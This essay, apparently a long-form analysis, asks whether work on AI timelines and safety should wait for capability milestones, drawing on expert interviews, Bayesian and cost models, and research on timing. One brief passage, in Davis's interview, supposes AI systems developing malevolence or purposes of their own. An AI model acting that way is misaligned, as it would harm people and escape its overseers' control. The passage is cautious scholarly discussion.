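# Capability milestones as triggers for work on AI timelines and AI safety

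## The proposal to wait for a milestone, and who has made it

A capability milestone is a task that an AI system either performs to a stated standard or does not, such as beating the world chess champion. Researchers have used such milestones to argue about how capable machines must become before it is worth putting serious effort into forecasting advanced AI or making it safe. Some computer scientists have argued that machines are nowhere near that point, and a few have described what they would need to see to change their minds.

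A milestone becomes a trigger when someone ties it in advance to an action, such as starting or expanding a research effort. The debate is mostly about work on AI timelines and AI safety. An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when a given level of AI will exist. Ben Pace, in an entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this debate, applies the term to almost any level, including human-level AI, success on a particular benchmark, and a simulation of a mouse's intelligence. Safety work is research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm. The level that most people in the debate care about is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

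"Human level" can mean the level of an average person, a competent professional (expert level) or the best person alive. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, a list whose entries all went into a 2016 survey of AI experts, shows how far apart these levels can be. One task is to translate about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but has no skill as a translator. Another is to translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of human experts, with a single parallel document to work from. Both are human-level translation, but a machine could manage the first many years before the second.

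Abilities also arrive unevenly. William Uther, an AI researcher, remarked around 2012 that machines already played chess better than the best humans and drove cars roughly as well as people, while no robot could clean up a child's messy bedroom. (Nor, he added, could any child.)

Five candidate milestones give the question some substance:

- Expert-level translation: a machine translates as well as a competent professional translator.
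- Human-level vision: a machine makes sense of what it sees about as well as a person does.
- Proof-finding: a machine finds proofs of mathematical statements by itself.
- Autonomous medical planning: a machine chooses and adjusts a patient's tests and treatment without a clinician approving each step.
- Whole-brain emulation: a computer model of a particular brain is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour.

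Different people proposed these milestones for different purposes. Translation is on AI Impacts' list. Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Arizona, named vision among the problems that researchers had to solve before AI could become more than a set of specialised assistants. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, counted "AI doctors" among his warning signs. Advocates of emulation include the neuroscientist Randal Koene. MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) describes his field as the precise functional reconstruction of neural tissue.

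Mathematicians are well suited to judge whether an AI can find proofs, and Timothy Gowers of Cambridge recently assessed some real cases. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he called ten problems solved by OpenAI's system extraordinarily impressive, but pointed out that the famous results among them were counterexamples. A counterexample refutes a general claim with one case in which it fails, whereas a proof of the claim has to cover every case. Anyone who wants to use proof-finding as a trigger has to say beforehand whether counterexamples count.

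### Asking experts for a sign

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, made the most direct attempt to get researchers to name milestones. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates his interviews to 2011–2013. Kruel emailed a fixed set of questions to anyone prominent he could find and published every answer he had permission to publish. He had no sampling scheme, so the result is a collection of opinions rather than a survey. Gowers and Koene both took part, although Gyrodiot lists their interviews among those that Kruel did not repost to LessWrong.

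The dates that Kruel collected help explain why someone might prefer a milestone to a date. Richard Loosemore thought AI was 50% likely to be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming by 2020, while Kevin Korb's year was 2200. Some estimates were also less serious than they looked. Michael Littman, a specialist in reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and reward), gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. He later explained that the year came from a graph about 3-SAT, a classic logic problem that takes about 2^n steps to solve by brute force, where n is the number of variables. Researchers had found algorithms that needed only c^n steps, and had lowered c over the decades. Littman had once fitted a line to the values of c, and it dropped below 1 in 2050. At that point 3-SAT, which most computer scientists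 believe to be intractable, would become easy. Littman said he was mostly being cheeky and put little stake in the graph.

In his early questionnaire, Kruel therefore also asked respondents whether they could think of any milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years.

Hector Levesque, who works on how machines can represent knowledge, named reading comprehension at the level of a 10-year-old as a milestone. Most of the others who received the question in his round would not name one. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, thought that human intelligence involves too many abilities for a single milestone to work. He did say that Andrew Ng, Geoffrey Hinton and others who were modelling the neocortex with deep networks were on the right track. David Plaisted said it depended on the interaction of many capabilities, and Peter Bentley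 said that the necessary advances were too many to describe. Uther, in a later round, replied that he still did not know what Kruel meant by human-level intelligence.

Littman could suggest no better milestone than "slightly subhuman intelligence", which he wrote with a question mark. He pictured human intelligence as many layers of interacting subsystems, most of them hard to get right, where getting one right improves the whole very little. He therefore expected the last five years before human-level AI to be "pretty boring", like a person's development between the ages of 12 and 17, with milestones that would seem minor beside the rapid gains at the start. If he is right, triggers would work poorly, because the conspicuous achievements come early, when they are weak evidence about AGI, and the more informative ones are easy to miss.

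Kruel's last set of questions omits the milestone question, but several people more or less answered it anyway, and they tended to give Levesque's answer. Michael Dyer, who worked on getting machines to understand stories, thought that language made humans masters of the planet, so the real question was when computers would understand it as well as people do. He was unimpressed by Watson, the IBM program that had won *Jeopardy!*, because it could not read a child's story and answer questions about what the characters wanted and why. Cohen said that anything that could understand what it read would become vastly more generative than humans. Monica Anderson, an independent AI researcher, estimated the chance of a program truly understanding a language at the level of a 14-year-old as 10% by 2014, 50% by 2018 and 90% by 2022. She expected perfect translation to be one of the results.

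So four people settled on nearly the same milestone, but the three who also said or implied how long after it the thing to worry about would arrive agreed much less. Levesque accepted Kruel's five years. Cohen expected the jump past human ability to take days, weeks or months. Anderson gave even odds that AI could do science and mathematics as well as people by 2026, eight years after her date for the 14-year-old reader. Their endpoints differ slightly, but a research group that waited for machines to read would have had most of a decade on Anderson's view and perhaps no time on Cohen's.

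Whole-brain emulation raised a different difficulty, because a working emulation of a human brain would already be a human-level machine, which makes it an odd sort of advance warning. It would mainly be useful as a sign of what comes afterwards. Korb thought that runaway self-improvement would follow if AGI came from design breakthroughs, but need not if it came from copying recordings of a brain. He put the chance of rapid self-improvement by the copying route at about zero. Laurent Orseau, another of Kruel's respondents, also imagined a sudden ability to copy a human brain into a computer, and guessed that people would be relatively slow to improve on the copy.

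### Nilsson's alternative to waiting

Nilsson disliked the question about human-level AI, so he replaced it with his own. In an earlier essay he had proposed the employment test as a successor to the Turing test (in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's). The employment test measures how many of the jobs that people do a machine could do. In his answer to Kruel, Nilsson set the threshold at around 80% of jobs, done at least as well as humans do them, and gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

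This improves on "human level" because it refers to things people can observe, but Nilsson left it underspecified, as readers of the interview quickly noticed. If every occupation counts equally, a job that only one person in the world holds counts as much as truck driving. If each job is weighted by how many people hold it, the weights shift whenever machines take over some work and the workers move elsewhere. A hostile reader could even count holding a door open as a job. The 80% threshold might therefore be much closer than Nilsson supposed, or it might keep getting further away as the economy adapts.

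Unlike most milestones, such as beating the chess champion, the employment test comes in degrees. Observers can follow the share of jobs within reach of machines as it rises to 10%, then 20%, and beyond. Nilsson's advice on funding was also gradual. Kruel had asked how much money the world needed to spend on reducing risks from AI, on a scale that ran from "less" through "little more" and "much more" to "vastly more". Nilsson replied that work on the problem should go on alongside work on AGI, starting now with a little more and expanding through the higher grades as AGI came closer.

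He was not alarmed when he said this. He put the chance that badly done AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01%, and thought terrorists with nuclear weapons were a greater danger. But he also gave 90% odds that a human-level machine, by his employment measure, would make itself massively superhuman in under five years, and 50% odds that it would do so within days. Someone who believes both has a decent reason to spend a small amount early, because the risk looks small but there may be no time to start from nothing once such a machine exists.

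John Tromp, a computer scientist who studies board games, said that research on AI risk becomes more important as people hand computers more control over critical industrial, medical and economic processes. He saw little risk as long as computers only assist humans who remain in control. A trigger based on this view would depend on what people let machines do, so machines could become extremely capable without setting it off. Of the five candidate milestones, only autonomous medical planning depends even partly on such a decision, since a hospital has to choose to remove the clinician from the process.

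### The case for waiting

Several of Kruel's respondents thought safety work could largely wait, mostly because AGI was far away. Uther thought it was worthwhile for a few researchers but not urgent. Levesque observed that the technology was well behind what people had once predicted, and that concern was low as a result. Plaisted had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that more people did not worry about them, but he was not worried for the moment because the problems of AI seemed so difficult.

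Distance alone is a weak reason to wait, since people often prepare for distant things. In an interview summarised in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), Littman gave a further reason: nobody could work productively on the risk until many breakthroughs had been made. He expected machines as smart as humans to arrive eventually. When he called them far off, he meant mainly that much technical and conceptual work remained, and only secondarily that they were many years away. He did not believe that researchers could reach AGI by scaling up deep neural networks and reinforcement learning without learning anything new about intelligence. Working with deep learning had lowered his opinion of it. When he tried to replicate published results, he often found that they depended on a set of parameters being in just the right range.

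He complained that people working on AI risk lacked feedback. They were making deductions that were consistent with one another but that nobody tested against the world, and he thought that if nobody can tell whether something is progress, it probably isn't. He had skimmed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that tried to turn concerns about AI risk into ordinary machine-learning research, and he liked part of it. He thought getting better at specifying what we want from a machine was a great research problem, and he worked on it himself. But he valued that work for existing systems and did not see how it could help with AGI when nobody knew what AGI would look like.

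Littman had earlier made a different objection to Kruel, who asked him whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before building AGI. Littman said no because he thought it was impossible, since even humans are not provably friendly after thousands of years of practice in negotiating with them. No milestone could answer that objection, but the 2017 one does imply an unusual trigger, which is a change in what is known about how AGI will work. A machine that translated flawlessly, or read X-rays better than any radiologist, would not meet this condition unless researchers could also learn something about the design of AGI from the machine's design.

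It is unclear how far Littman would have changed his view if the condition had been met. His interviewer asked him to suppose that AGI needed only more engineering on current techniques. Littman found this so far from what he believed that he could hardly reason from it, and guessed, without much confidence, that loss of control would still not be among the most urgent problems.

Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who has spent much of his career on common sense in machines. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, from August 2019, he called safety work on advanced AI a very low priority compared with cybercrime and insecure devices. He gave autonomous AI less than a 1% chance of becoming one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years, and said he would be surprised to see across-the-board human-level AI within fifty years. He said that computers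 lacked basic common sense, that nobody knew how to represent the meaning of a sentence or a scene, and that there was no good theory of learning. He did not think the field was even trying to solve these problems.

His interviewer, Robert Long, then asked what evidence would change his views. Davis mentioned startling progress on understanding, a discovery that certain kinds of AI system inherently become malevolent or develop purposes of their own (which he thought wildly unlikely), and a social situation in which people developed such systems without control. Long asked what progress in understanding would look like, and Davis gave three examples: a system that could answer all the questions in a dataset of the kind he had described in a 2016 paper, made up of science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers; a program that could read basic narrative text and answer questions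 about it; and a program that could watch a film and do the same. Machine translation and vision have both improved a lot since 2019, so the answer to whether anyone has met Davis's tests has changed too.

However, meeting these milestones would not by itself have made Davis a supporter of safety work. A program that could follow films would have answered perhaps a third of his case. He said that progress on understanding would change his timeline and make the problem harder, but his other disagreements had nothing to do with timelines. He denied that great intelligence brings great power, arguing that Neolithic villagers could kill a genius from 2019 no matter how much he knew. He thought building a machine that people can switch off was not all that difficult. He also expected any AI with common sense to see that turning the world into paperclips is pointless, so on this view the progress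 that brings AGI closer also removes part of the danger.

Etzioni came closest to proposing a trigger in the full sense. His 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", compared warning signs to the canaries that miners carried underground, which collapsed from bad air before the miners did. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes that a reader posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the canaries:

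- the automatic formulation of learning problems, so that the machine itself decides what there is to learn, a job that human engineers otherwise do for it;
- fully self-driving cars;
- AI doctors;
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas, which are short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that only common sense can resolve.

Etzioni left the full Turing test off the list because he thought it would be too late by the time an AI passed it. He said that when a canary collapsed, people should design reliable off-switches and settle which red lines AI must not cross, and he claimed there would be ample time to do this before human-level AI arrived. He discussed the signs of approaching AGI again that October, in a conversation that Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) published as *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020).

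Etzioni's plan depends mostly on that claim about time. It would fail if the off-switches took longer to design than the gap between the canaries' collapse and AGI, even if he is right that the canaries will collapse first and that AGI is unlikely within a couple of decades. Levesque, Cohen and Anderson could not agree on how long the gap would be for a single milestone, and Etzioni's claim covers four.

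Driverless cars show a second weakness. In 2020 Etzioni still listed them as a sign to wait for. Some eight years earlier, Uther had said that robots drove roughly as well as humans, and Nilsson had told Kruel that AI probably exceeded the performance of many translators, so for them these milestones were partly in the past. The word "fully" presumably explains the difference, but people will disagree about whether a milestone has been reached if that depends on one adverb.

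### Three uses of a milestone

Much of the disagreement among these researchers comes from using one milestone for several purposes. A milestone can be evidence that AGI is near, proof that useful safety work has become possible, or a way to persuade other people. An achievement that suits one of these purposes may be useless for the others.

A milestone is good evidence only to the extent that the task is linked to general intelligence. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* recommends tracking progress and calibrating forecasts with specific capabilities that lie on the path to more advanced AI. But people tend to find out whether a task was on that path only after a machine has done it. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes the usual cycle, in which a machine solves the problem by unmysterious means, people conclude that the problem never required intelligence, and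 everyone starts again amid complaints about moving goalposts. Peter Gacs, a theorist of computation, predicted much the same to Kruel. He said people would come to regard any tasks that machines took over as unworthy of humans, so nobody would ever have to acknowledge the victory.

Whether researchers can do safety work yet depends on whether they have systems to study that resemble the dangerous ones. A clumsy program built on the same principles as a future AGI would do more to answer Littman's objection than an impressive one built on principles that don't lead to AGI. Reaching some milestones also requires some safety work. The reader who took notes on Etzioni's article pointed out that nobody will put driverless cars and AI doctors into general use without first solving limited versions of the safety problem, though those solutions might not carry over to AGI.

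To persuade outsiders, an achievement must be something they can see and understand, which has little to do with how much it reveals about how near AGI is. Littman's group demonstrated its learning algorithms on robots because non-technical people follow a robot more easily than pages of equations. After every demonstration, someone asked whether this was the first step toward Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. The robots alarmed people even though they showed almost nothing about how near AGI was. Dyer thought Watson had similarly misled the public by making language look like a solved problem. If Littman was right about the boring last five years, the strongest evidence will persuade hardly anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of safety work, has made the related argument that no "fire alarm" for AGI will ever make it socially acceptable to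 react. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) takes up Etzioni's metaphor more hopefully and proposes a method for identifying early warning signs that could support democratic governance of AI.

Nilsson and Littman disagreed mainly about whether people could already do something useful with a little money. Nilsson believed they could, and Littman, at least by 2017, believed they could not. Their even-odds years, 2050 and 2062, are close together by the standards of Kruel's series, and both men thought the danger of extinction tiny. A milestone that proved AGI to be ten years closer would have done little to resolve that disagreement.

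## When waiting for a milestone makes sense

A trigger has four parts: an indicator (the milestone itself), an inference from the milestone to the date of AGI, a lead time (the years safety work needs before the dangerous system exists), and an action. Etzioni supplied the indicators and the action but said very little about the inference or the lead time.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives two rough examples of lead times in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). A book takes about five years to go from first plans to real impact. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field he called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

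Waiting works if the gap between the milestone and the arrival of the dangerous system is longer than the lead time. If a field takes ten years to build and the gap is seven, the milestone is a late signal, because work that starts then will finish three years after the system arrives. This is true even if the milestone is a perfectly reliable sign of AGI. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, where a machine reaches the milestone although advanced AI is still far off.

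Nobody knows the gap in advance, so a plan can only require a high enough probability that the gap will exceed the lead time. The required probability depends on how much worse it is to start late than to start early unnecessarily.

### What people learn from a milestone

The inference is an application of Bayes' rule. Take "soon" to mean within 20 years, and suppose that someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving soon. They are watching a milestone that a machine will reach within five years with probability 0.8 if AGI is soon, and 0.3 if it is not. (These numbers are illustrative, as are the costs further down.)

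Out of 100 possible futures, AGI is soon in 20, and a machine reaches the milestone in 16 of those. A machine also reaches it in 24 of the other 80. So if the milestone falls, the probability that AGI is soon becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

and if five years pass without it, the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.04 / 0.60 ≈ 7%.

Success doubles the probability of AGI within 20 years, and failure cuts it to a third of its earlier value. But even after a success, AGI is more than 20 years away in 24 cases out of 40, and a group that starts work at this point will have responded to a false alarm in those cases.

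The milestone is informative only because 0.8 and 0.3 differ. If its probability were 0.8 in both cases, it would occur in 16 of the 20 futures where AGI is soon and 64 of the 80 where it is not. AGI would then be soon in 16 of the 80 futures where the milestone occurs, which is 20% again. We would learn nothing about whether AGI is soon from such a milestone, however difficult or impressive the task is.

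The two results, weighted by their probabilities, also have to average out to the starting point. A 40% chance of ending at 40% plus a 60% chance of ending at 7% comes to about 20%. So someone who is already almost sure that a machine will reach the milestone within five years can't learn much from seeing it happen, and would learn a lot only if it didn't.

A starting probability of 20% is close to what some people in the field have believed. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) collected eight estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute of the ratio between the chance of AGI within 20 years and the chance of it arriving 20 to 70 years out. The median was 0.22, which implies an 18% chance of AGI within 20 years if it arrives within 70. Ord now gives about the same probability, 1 in 5, to transformative AI within just five years. By this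 he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Whether 40% is a useful warning depends on the lead time. If the news comes at the end of the five years, "soon" now means at most 15 years away. A group whose work needs 15 years therefore has a 40% chance of not finishing before AGI arrives. Waiting would not be the cause in every case, because AGI might arrive so early that the group would not have finished even if it had started five years earlier.

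### What waiting costs

Suppose that safety work costs 1 unit a year, the milestone is 10 years off, and a late start loses 100 units. Waiting for the milestone saves 10 units, but if the probability of a late start is q, it also carries an expected loss of 100q. Waiting is therefore better only if q is below 10%.

Waiting for a milestone makes sense when the probability that it leads to a late start is below a threshold. That threshold is the resources the work would use each year, times the years of waiting, divided by the loss from a late start. If waiting saves 10 units, the threshold is 1% when a late start would lose 1,000 units and 50% when it would lose 20.

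The example leaves out discounting, which would favour waiting because the loss comes later than the savings and would shrink more. It also leaves out the chance that AGI comes before the milestone, which counts against waiting because the people waiting would never get a signal.

People disagree about whether preparing too late is so much worse than preparing too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, gives both sides. Language models drafted most of it under the direction of researchers, who checked the text. According to the report, the results could be severe if AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, whereas if it arrives in 2050, people who prepared in the 2020s will still have trained staff and ways of evaluating AI systems. But premature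 regulation could favour large incumbents and discourage research, and nobody can count the innovations that never happened. The argument that preparing too late is worse can also justify almost any amount of precaution, since it is always possible to point to a catastrophe.

Both sides seem right to me about different actions, so the yearly cost should depend on the action. Employing a few researchers might cost 1 unit a year. Restricting a whole industry might cost 5, in which case waiting ten years is better if the chance of a late signal is below 50%.

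The example also assumes that an early start prevents the entire loss. If it prevents only a tenth, because most of the early work turns out to be useless, it uses 10 units and saves at most 10, so waiting is better unless the signal is certain to come late. The quality of early work therefore matters about as much as the date of AGI.

### Working on the wrong problem

The best reason to expect early work to be poor is nearsightedness, Ord's term in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) for seeing a threat less clearly the further away it is. Ord imagined someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer, then learns that AI was not the largest risk, that a different part of AI mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers were going to do the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. She could have achieved more by waiting until she knew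 this. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. That was an informal guess, but it is low enough to make waiting the better choice in the example above.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019). He says that people will know more later and that resources saved now will have grown by then, so anyone who wants to spend early needs a special reason. He also thinks useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions, which is close to Littman's complaint. He asks us to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thinks building a field makes sense only when it would take about as long as the time left until someone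 needs it.

This is the lead-time condition again, so Hanson and the people he disagrees with may differ more about dates than about principle. Hanson thought AI was at least a century away. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, 12 years after he wrote, and the field of AI governance took about ten years to reach its present size. If we accept Ord's dates, Hanson's rule implies that it is time to build the field.

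Hanson also expects plenty of warning, because he thinks progress will come in many small steps. If AGI instead arrived in one jump at a random moment, with an average wait of 200 years, there would be a 1 in 200 chance of it every year, and the only safe time to work would be beforehand. With small steps, an expected wait of 200 years means AGI will take close to 200 years, and people can see how far they have come. As evidence for small steps, he says that the biggest jumps in locomotive performance since about 1800 made up a small part of the total improvement, and that citations are not very concentrated in a few papers in any academic field. Both are fairly indirect evidence about AI. But he is right that the question matters a great deal, since a trigger gives no warning if the milestone and AGI arrive in the same jump.

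He also worries that the public will have learned to dismiss warnings about AI by the time the danger is real. Cotton-Barratt similarly warned that if early work gives the impression that AI is definitely coming soon and it doesn't come, the field may look silly and find it harder to get attention for the more likely case where AI comes later. He thought people could guard against this.

### Work that has to come early

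Ord did not conclude from nearsightedness that everyone should wait. He thought some kinds of work were worth more the earlier people did them:

- Course setting, which means finding out whether a movement or field is heading in the wrong direction and turning it round. The sooner it turns, the less effort it wastes.
- Self-improvement, such as education or better management, which gives people more years in which to use what they have gained.
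- Growth, above all persuading others to join. Ord thought that an extra hour of this early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Money grows more slowly, and at a real return of a few per cent a year it takes two or three decades to double.
- Work with serial depth, where each stage has to be complete before the next can begin, like the floors of a skyscraper. Hiring more people at the end can't make up for the lost time.

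He was least certain about serial depth. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, and he did not know how many years ahead AI research would need to start. Serial depth is the main reason direct research on safety would have a long lead time. If a large budget could compress the work into two years, people could safely wait for a much later milestone.

In 2014, Ord relied on surveys in which the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended that people concentrate on direction, skills and growth for the next decade and do more of the specific research after that. He allowed for some specialist research early on, because it could show whether the risk was credible, attract academics and keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. That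 decade ended in 2024, so under his schedule it is now time for more of the specific research.

Cotton-Barratt replied that Ord had underrated direct work even in 2014, because nobody knew when AI would arrive. Many people would have time to do such work if AI came late, but only those already doing it could help if AI came soon.

He made the argument precise with a model that compares extra work aimed at AI arriving soon (S, within 20 years) with extra work aimed at AI arriving later (L, in 20 to 70 years). When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, he argues, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and one more unit of work is worth about 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do before the deadline. This gives

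value of S / value of L = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of facing the problem and n measures how relevant today's work will be to it. The median estimates from his colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together they give 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, although the scenario itself was much less likely.

The result is sensitive to the last ratio. The five estimates of it ran from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 lowers the answer to 0.46. Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. In that model, the result depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, not on the date. His colleagues' median estimate of the ratio between those amounts was 3, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half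 times as valuable. He deliberately built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth was somewhere in between.

Despite this uncertainty, I think the argument still holds against postponing all work until a milestone is reached, though it gives little guidance on how much early work to do. A group that does nothing until then gives up most of its chance to help in the early scenarios, which are not negligible in either of Cotton-Barratt's models.

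A more recent model quantifies the two usual claims of those who advocate waiting, that later research will be more productive and that early results will go out of date. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a single AI lab should pause development if it can do so only once, for 12 months, and puts the freed computing power into safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, which takes 18 months at full speed. Without the pause, the probability of catastrophe in the model is 75%.

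| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that stays useful to the end | Best month to begin | Fall in risk if the pause begins at once | Fall in risk at the best month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

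Waiting makes a real difference only in the last row, where both claims are true, and the gain there is only 3 percentage points. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements.

These results don't carry over directly to the decades before such systems exist. In Gan's model, the AI is already dangerous while the lab delays the pause, so doing research later leaves some of the danger uncovered. When there is no danger yet, waiting doesn't have that disadvantage, and either claim alone would be enough reason to do a given month of research later. This is the same as Ord's point about nearsightedness. But waiting for this reason requires knowing when the danger begins, which everyone in Gan's model knows.

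### Starting with the forecast

Forecasting should start at an earlier milestone than other safety work, and possibly without waiting for one, because it takes few resources and helps people decide when to start everything else. If it takes a tenth of the resources of the safety work in the earlier example, or 1 unit over ten years, lowering the chance of a late start by one percentage point is enough to justify it. Forecasting is a form of what Ord calls course setting, which he thought people should do first.

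Forecasting AI timelines also seems hard to postpone until a milestone is reached, because choosing the milestone itself requires forecasts. Someone has to estimate how likely machines are to reach it if AGI is near, how likely they are to reach it otherwise, and how long the gap between the milestone and AGI will be. A plan to start forecasting only at the milestone therefore relies on forecasts that nobody has made carefully.

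Even Hanson, who wanted most of the work to wait, said he would like someone to track the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of AI progress. This measure is similar to Nilsson's employment test, and tracking it would cost very little.

We won't get a date from forecasting, though. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, and he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible. But even a forecast that never becomes more precise can justify precautions. Ord compares a government that picks whichever timeline it likes to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

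Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance, and they recommend asking conditional questions instead. For a trigger, the obvious question is how many years after the milestone AGI will arrive if a machine reaches the milestone by a given date.

### One switch or a gradual increase

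The simplest trigger is a switch from no work before the milestone to full effort after it. Nilsson recommended a gradual increase instead.

The Bayesian example supports Nilsson. The milestone moved the probability from 20% to 40%, and it would be strange to think that 20% justified no effort and 40% justified all of it. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model also supports him, because it makes the first few researchers on a problem worth far more than the same number added to a large field. If work starts only when the milestone is reached, the problem goes without those first researchers until then.

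In economic theory, the option to delay an irreversible investment has value because a firm may learn something in the meantime, so the firm should usually expect more than a small profit before it commits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this theory to companies deciding when to adopt AI, and adds a middle option, which is to run a small, inexpensive pilot. The pilot teaches a company things about its own organisation that it would not learn by waiting. A small safety programme could do the same for a government or a funder. But the theory also requires that the possible loss be bounded, as it is for a company that buys software too late, and the loss from starting work on AGI safety too late may not be.

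Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how quickly a funder should spend its money to give AGI the best chance of going well. The best rate in their model was usually between 5% and 35% of the funder's capital each year. They thought the community was spending at most 3%. For safety problems of medium difficulty, a funder with a median AGI date of 2050 should spend about 10% a year during the 2020s, compared with about 12% for a median of 2040 and about 30% for 2030. A milestone that moved a funder's median from 2040 to 2030 should therefore have more than doubled its spending, but the funder should already have been spending about 12% a year.

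Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm" to the model, after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of its remaining money. The model's measure of success improved by 36% when the funder could spend 10% of its money over six months after the alarm, and by 56% when it could spend 20% over a year. The alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it went off, which they had not expected. The inputs are their own guesses, and no real milestone would reveal the date of AGI, so I would not put much weight on the percentages. Still, the higher spending before the alarm is a reason to doubt that people who expect a warning should spend less in the meantime.

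A plan to act at a single milestone is easy to explain, and outsiders can see whether somebody has kept the promise, whereas someone can keep a promise to do "more" by doing very little. A gradual plan can keep some of these advantages by tying a specific change to each of several milestones. Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing any plan that assumes AGI is far away once AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. They also suggest that security measures should follow what AI systems can do, while help for workers can follow what actually happens to jobs.

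In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord also argued for balancing effort across AI's possible arrival dates, though he granted that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first. For example, a book that takes five years to write keeps about 80% of its expected value if there is a 1 in 5 chance that it comes out too late.

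## Expert-level machine translation

For decades there was a respectable argument that no machine could translate well without understanding the text. If the argument is sound, a machine that translates as well as a professional must also know a lot about the world, so expert-level translation would be a good trigger.

The best-known version comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and one of the first people to work on machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) made up a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing implement or a playpen, so a French translator has to choose between *stylo* and *parc*. Readers choose the playpen without noticing because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which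 is knowledge that dictionaries and grammars don't supply.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone should give the machine the knowledge. He thought this hopeless, because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. Bar-Hillel also disagreed with Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start the field. Weaver thought that enough of the surrounding words would make a word's meaning clear. Bar-Hillel said this was true only for intelligent readers.

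His practical conclusion was milder than his title. He admitted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, but argued that as long as they sometimes appeared, a service that promised the quality of a qualified human translator would need a human post-editor to correct the machine's output.

Pronouns cause the same trouble. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" into French, the translator has to decide what "it" refers to, because the French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer but not the grammar. Levesque proposed Winograd schemas like this one as a test, and Etzioni later put them on his list of canaries.

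The argument still had supporters in 1995. Macklovitch (1995) considered the need for knowledge from outside language inescapable, and Nirenburg (1995) recommended Bar-Hillel's work to researchers.

### How the task gave way

Bar-Hillel argued that good translation needs knowledge of the world and that no machine could acquire that knowledge. The first claim has held up much better than the second.

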